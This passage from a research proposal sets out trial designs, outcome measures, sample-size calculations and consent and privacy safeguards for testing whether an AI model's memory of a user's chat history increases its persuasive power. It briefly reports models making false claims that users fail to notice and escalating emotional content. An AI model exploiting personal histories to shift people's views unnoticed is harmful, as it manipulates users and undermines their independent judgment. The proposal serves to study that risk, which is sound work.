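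The main limitation of this design is that participants would talk to an unfamiliar research chatbot, while an assistant they already trust might gain more persuasive power from the same record. A result near zero could also mean that the software failed to find the useful parts of the history. The trial would therefore give a lower limit on how much a record can increase persuasion, and researchers would have to repeat it as models and search methods improve.

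### Separating the record from the relationship

The second design compares a familiar assistant with an unfamiliar one, and access to the user's record with no access. Participants would use an assistant set up for the study for everyday tasks for two or three months. In a final session, an assistant would try to persuade them of something. Researchers would randomly decide whether this was the familiar assistant or one with a new name, appearance and manner, and whether its input included the user's record. The underlying model would be the same throughout.

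Average agreement in the four groups might look like this (invented numbers):

| | Record withheld | Record in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar assistant | 58 | 60 |
| Familiar assistant | 59.5 | 63 |

Here the record adds 2 pp when the assistant is unfamiliar, and familiarity adds 1.5 pp without a record. If the two effects added up, the group with both would be at 61.5%. It is at 63%, so the record adds 1.5 pp more when the user already knows the assistant. An experiment in which users don't know the assistant, like the main design, would miss that extra effect.

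Both of the unusual combinations occur in real life, through imported memories and incognito chats.

Existing studies of repeated use include parts of this design but can't replace it. Carrillo and colleagues measured persuasion after each weekly conversation, which would show when an effect appears. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* separately links familiarity to how people told their stories and memory to how personal the help seemed. But the companion chatbot in that study remembered earlier sessions, so familiarity and the stored record grew together.

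The group with a familiar assistant and no record would be the hardest to interpret. If the nurse mentions her mother, and the assistant she has used for three months asks who that is, she may feel let down. The result would then reflect her disappointment as well as the assistant's lack of useful information. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing a topic she hadn't discussed before and telling the assistant in every group not to mention past conversations. They should also ask participants afterward whether the assistant seemed to have forgotten anything.

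Changing an assistant's appearance may not make it feel new to participants, who could recognize its style or carry over trust from one AI to another. People paid to use an assistant for a few months also may not develop the same trust in it as people who chose their own and used it for a year.

### A trial of memory on a live service

In the third design, a company that runs an assistant would invite users to join a trial and randomly switch memory on or off for those who agreed. The trial would last at least six months, and participants would otherwise use the assistant as usual. Of the three designs, only this one would measure memory's effect when people ask their own questions at times they choose.

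The trial could test whether memory influences people when nobody has told the assistant to persuade them. Regular surveys could check whether the memory group became more certain of its views, took more of the assistant's advice or consulted fewer other people. The trial could also test whether months of memory make a later attempt at persuasion more effective. For this test, users would agree in advance to one or more conversations in which the assistant argued for a position the researchers had chosen at random.

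Any difference would be the total effect of memory, which could have several causes. People with memory might use the assistant more, tell it more and trust it more, and the assistant would know more about them. The company could isolate the effect of that knowledge in the final conversation. It still has the saved chats of users whose memory was off, so it could build a record from those chats and give it to the assistant for half of these users. Both halves would have had six months without memory, so only the assistant's knowledge of them would differ.

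People in the group without memory might also get around the restriction. The nurse could paste the same paragraph about her family into every new chat, or switch to a competitor's assistant that remembers her. Either would make the groups more alike, so the effect of memory would look smaller. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their use of other AI systems and found that adjusting for that use didn't change their results, but their trial lasted only five days.

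If the assistant isn't instructed to persuade, the trial can't show how much persuasion a company could achieve by instructing it to. Even the final conversations would test only the instructions and topics that users had consented to.

Researchers could run a smaller version without the company's help. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants asked their own ChatGPT accounts a fixed set of questions. They were instructed to use a particular model, share their saved memories, leave those memories unedited until the study ended, and start a new chat for each question. A persuasion study could use the same steps and tell a randomly chosen half of the participants to switch memory off first.

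This method works for neutral questions, such as the nurse's question about statins, where the aim is to see whether memory changes the answer and then the user's opinion. It works less well when the assistant has to be told to persuade, because participants would have to paste in that instruction themselves. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing participants the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect.

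### What simulated users can replace

Some questions can be studied without human participants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test of how a user's profile and earlier conversation affect a model's replies. The test uses the same 3,298 cases in each of 13 conditions. The profile can match the simulated user, belong to someone else or be absent, and the preceding 32,000 tokens of conversation vary independently of the profile. Some conditions use a long analytical conversation instead of a personal one, to check whether length alone changes the replies.

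A test like this could come before the main trial and cost far less. It would show whether the model uses a history, whether it detects that a history belongs to someone else, and which way of searching or summarizing the history gives the most relevant replies. If a model wrote almost the same arguments with and without the nurse's history, recruiting thousands of people to read them would be of little use.

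Simulated users can also cover periods too long for any trial. Kirti and colleagues built a system that sold insurance to the same personas over 11 simulated years. Long simulations help find faults, such as a memory system that keeps offering a discount the customer has already refused.

Simulated users can't show how much real people's opinions would change. A simulated nurse doesn't get tired of the subject, resent a remark about her mother or stop using the assistant. Han and colleagues found only a loose match between real people and their simulated versions, which is a reason for caution even about using simulations to predict which conversations would work best.

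Researchers could use the main trial to improve the simulations. They could build a simulated version of each participant from the donated history, predict how far that person's opinion would move, and compare the prediction with the real result. Simulations that predicted opinion change accurately for many people and topics would be much better evidence than the current ones.

### What to measure

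*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* lists many outcomes that experiments have counted as persuasion, including attitude change, intentions, compliance, policy support and ratings of how persuasive a message was. Some of these are much closer to real behavior than others. The trials proposed here should measure at least five things.

**Attitude toward an assigned position.** Participants would rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, so the results would be comparable with earlier ones. Researchers should randomly assign the side the model argues for. They should also avoid statements that nearly everyone already supports or rejects, because ratings near either end of the scale have little room to move. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate support for this reason and balanced left-wing and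 right-wing positions.

Researchers would also ask participants, in a separate question, how sure they are of their opinion. Otherwise the trial would miss reinforcement, in which people become more certain of a view they already hold. Reinforcement is most likely when the model argues for the participant's own side, so the random assignment should include some conversations of this kind.

A study could measure persuasion with a choice that costs participants money, such as how much of a bonus to give to a charity the model had argued for. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they donated. The study should offer only one charity. Caffier and colleagues let people divide ten cents among six, so giving more to one left less for the others, and they needed extra checks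 to make sure this hadn't distorted the results.

**Awareness of influence.** *DeliberationBench* asked participants whether the chatbot had changed their views on any of the proposals, and had them explain their answer. Researchers could compare the share who say yes with the measured change in views. If a model with the nurse's history moved people further than one with a short profile, but no more of them noticed, users couldn't be expected to protect themselves. Researchers should ask this question after measuring the other outcomes, since it might make people reconsider their answers. Ratings of persuasiveness also belong here rather than in the main result, because Wei and colleagues treat them as distinct from changes in attitude.

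A study should measure the effect again after at least a month, and preferably after several, because an effect that disappears within days matters much less unless the assistant can keep renewing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a small effect on opinions after five to ten months, but no detectable effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

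Participants also drop out, and not always at random. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers checked their results by assuming that these people's opinions hadn't changed. The DeepMind trial lost about one in ten participants in five days, and a six-month trial would probably lose many more. If people whose assistant had no memory quit because it was less useful, those who stayed would no longer be comparable with the memory group. Researchers should therefore survey everyone they assigned, including those who stopped using the assistant.

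### How many people the trials would need

The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect and on how much individual results vary. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is roughly:

n = 15.7 × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation of the outcome within a group. The constant comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the study's power) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

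The table assumes an SD of 15 pp.

| Difference to detect | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 pp | 175 | 700 |
| 2 pp | 880 | 3,500 |
| 1 pp | 3,530 | 14,100 |
| 0.43 pp | 19,100 | 76,400 |

The last row uses the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured from short profiles. Detecting a difference that small between any two of the four groups would require about as many participants as all of their experiments combined, and each participant would have to share months of private conversations.

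A null result from a trial the size of DeepMind's wouldn't rule out a small effect. Akbulut and colleagues planned the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations and aimed for 380 people per group. With an SD of 15 pp, 0.30 standard deviations would be 4.5 pp, about ten times the 0.43 pp gain from short profiles. If a trial of that size measured political opinions and found no difference, its 95% interval would still extend more than 2 pp on either side of zero, so it couldn't rule out a gain of 0.43 pp, or even one four times as large.

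The results depend heavily on the assumed SD of 15 pp, which is the variation in final opinions that remains after adjusting for people's first ratings. If final opinions had an SD of 30 pp and a correlation of 0.87 with first ratings, about 15 pp would remain. If the remaining SD were actually 20 pp, detecting a 1 pp difference would take 6,280 people per group instead of 3,530. A pilot study could estimate the remaining SD before researchers decide how many people to recruit.

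Donations vary much more. Their SD seems to have been about 40 pence on a £1 bonus in the experiment with professional canvassers, judging from its group sizes and margins of error. Detecting a difference of 3 pence would then take about 2,800 people per group, and a difference of 1 penny about 25,000. The donation measure could therefore detect only fairly large effects.

The follow-up would also need a large sample. If 40% of a 1 percentage point gain remained after a month, researchers would need about 22,100 people per group to detect the remaining 0.4 points. They would have to recruit even more to allow for dropouts.

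In the second design, detecting an average effect of 1 percentage point from the record would take about 7,060 people in total, because researchers can combine the results for familiar and unfamiliar assistants. Detecting whether the record's effect is 1 percentage point larger with a familiar assistant than with an unfamiliar one would take about 28,300, four times as many, because it requires comparing two differences, each with its own error.

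Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person discuss several issues. If everyone had one conversation with a model that used a short profile of them and another with a model that used their history, about 3,530 people could give the same precision as 7,060 people with one conversation each. This assumes that a person's responses to the two conversations are unrelated, and that the first conversation doesn't affect the second. Someone who had just talked to a model that used their history might be more wary in the next conversation. Varying the order would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

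Repeated conversations with the same participants could also show whether a few people respond strongly to personalization on every issue, which an average from single conversations can't.

The *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* study collected histories from 1,252 people. A trial with that many donors across two groups could detect a difference of about 2.4 percentage points, or 1.7 if each person had two conversations. It could therefore reveal only a large advantage from a long record. Since the central question is whether an assistant persuades better with a person's own history than with a short profile, a trial with limited funds should put most of its participants in those two groups. Researchers should also name this as the main comparison before seeing any results, because testing many comparisons makes a false positive more likely.

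### Consent, topics and debriefing

People can't give meaningful consent to the use of their chat history if they have forgotten what is in it. In the sample studied by Dash and colleagues, 54% of participants had saved memories containing data that European law specially protects, such as information about health. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that shows people what a model infers from their history and links each inference to the messages behind it. Participants in a persuasion trial could use it to review these inferences first and remove anything they didn't want the model to use. If many people removed their most personal conversations, the trial would underestimate how persuasive a model with the full history could be, so the researchers should record how much each person removed.

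Participants should also be able to agree to some uses and not others. Someone might let a model use her history in conversation with her but refuse to have it used for another participant or shared with other researchers. The consent form should say that the AI may try to change participants' minds. It needn't say in which conversation or toward which view, because revealing this could weaken the effect the trial is meant to measure. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, whose subjects didn't know they were in a study, shows how much opposition researchers can expect if they don't get consent.

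Harmless topics reduce the damage if persuasion works. Salvi and colleagues described their debates, on subjects such as school uniforms, as a "controlled, harmless setting". But a long record may be useless for a topic unrelated to the person's life. The nurse's history might contain a dozen facts relevant to the minimum wage and none relevant to school uniforms, so a trial on uniforms could find no effect even if a record makes an assistant much more persuasive on other topics. Topics should relate to participants' lives but leave them about equally well off whichever side they choose. Examples might be which of two reputable charities to support, or whether a council should spend money on parks or libraries.

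Trials should exclude some subjects, such as medical treatment, debt and family conflicts. A stored record may give an assistant the most influence on these subjects, but a trial can't ethically test whether a model can talk a participant out of taking a medicine. Researchers will have to extrapolate from safer topics, which makes estimates for these subjects less certain.

Ordinary debriefing may not be enough after a conversation that adapted to the participant. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that much of the existing guidance was written for people who had seen a single false article or post. A chatbot can reinforce a belief over several turns, and differently for each person. Wardle and colleagues also read transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people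 out of conspiracy theories. Some participants became angry at the chatbot, and Wardle and colleagues warn that these participants' beliefs may have grown stronger. They suggest stronger corrections, later check-ins and excluding people who seem especially prone to this reaction.

In a trial with donated histories, the debriefing could show each participant which details the model had used and correct any false claims in that person's conversation. Participants may not spot these claims themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

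The follow-up makes it harder to decide when to debrief participants. If researchers debrief them right away, the follow-up measures only the effect that remains after the correction. If researchers wait a month, some participants will hold a belief the model gave them for that month. For a harmless topic, researchers could compromise by correcting false claims immediately and waiting until after the follow-up to reveal which side the model was assigned and how it used the conversation history. Participants would have to agree to the delay in advance.

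The DeepMind trial sets some useful precedents. At the end, Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had left early, which group they had been in and offered to delete their data. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, they found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. A pilot would be even more important in a study where the model is told to persuade people and has access to months of their private worries.

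Wardle and colleagues also call for an independent advisory board to judge whether researchers should try to persuade people on a given topic. Such a board could approve the list of topics and decide in advance when to stop a trial, for example if participants reported distress.

### Third parties, donors and company data

Chat histories contain information about people who never agreed to take part. The nurse's includes her mother's illness, her quarrel with her brother and perhaps details about patients. Software could replace names with roles such as "brother" or "patient", which would help protect these people while keeping most of what a persuader could use, but a story can still identify someone without a name. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, exported files can also include the user's phone number, email address, and uploaded documents and images. A persuasion trial would rarely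 need these, so researchers could delete them before anyone looks at the data.

In the group whose model gets another person's history, the model could reveal that person's secrets to the participant. To reduce this risk, researchers could use only histories whose owners had agreed to this use, remove sensitive passages and have software check each reply before the participant sees it. They could also write fictional histories for this group, but then the groups' models would no longer get the same kind of text.

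Publishing full transcripts after the trial would let other researchers check the results, but it raises the same privacy problem. Wardle and colleagues warn that the detail in such conversations can identify people even without names. They suggest tiered access, with stricter conditions for more sensitive data. The instructions and model versions could be public, since others need them to repeat the experiment and they contain nothing personal.

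People who donate their histories will differ from typical users. Those in Dash and colleagues' study were mostly men, and about two-thirds were under 35. About 70% of the larger group they came from used the free version of ChatGPT. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the result applies only to the kind of people who donate. People who refuse because their histories are too sensitive could be the ones whose histories would most help an assistant persuade them.

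Researchers could check part of this problem by running a smaller experiment and inviting people who refuse to donate. Each participant would talk to a model that has either a short profile of them or no information about them. If the profile had the same effect on these people as on donors, researchers would have somewhat more reason to apply the other results to them too.

Donated files contain the conversations, but not necessarily the generated summary or the passages that the software added to the input for each reply. Without these, researchers can't tell whether the assistant overlooked a useful fact or never received it. Only the company running a live service can supply this information or randomly switch memory on and off for large numbers of users.

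A company has reason not to run or publish such a trial, because a large effect could alarm its customers and regulators. DeepMind did publish this kind of research, but the participants in its trial were recruits talking to a research chatbot. For a trial on a live service, outside researchers should choose which outcomes to measure, register their analysis in advance, and have the right to publish whatever they find. The data could stay on the company's computers, where the researchers would run their own analysis without copying anyone's conversations. They would still need to check a sample of the logs to confirm that memory was off for the users assigned to go without it.
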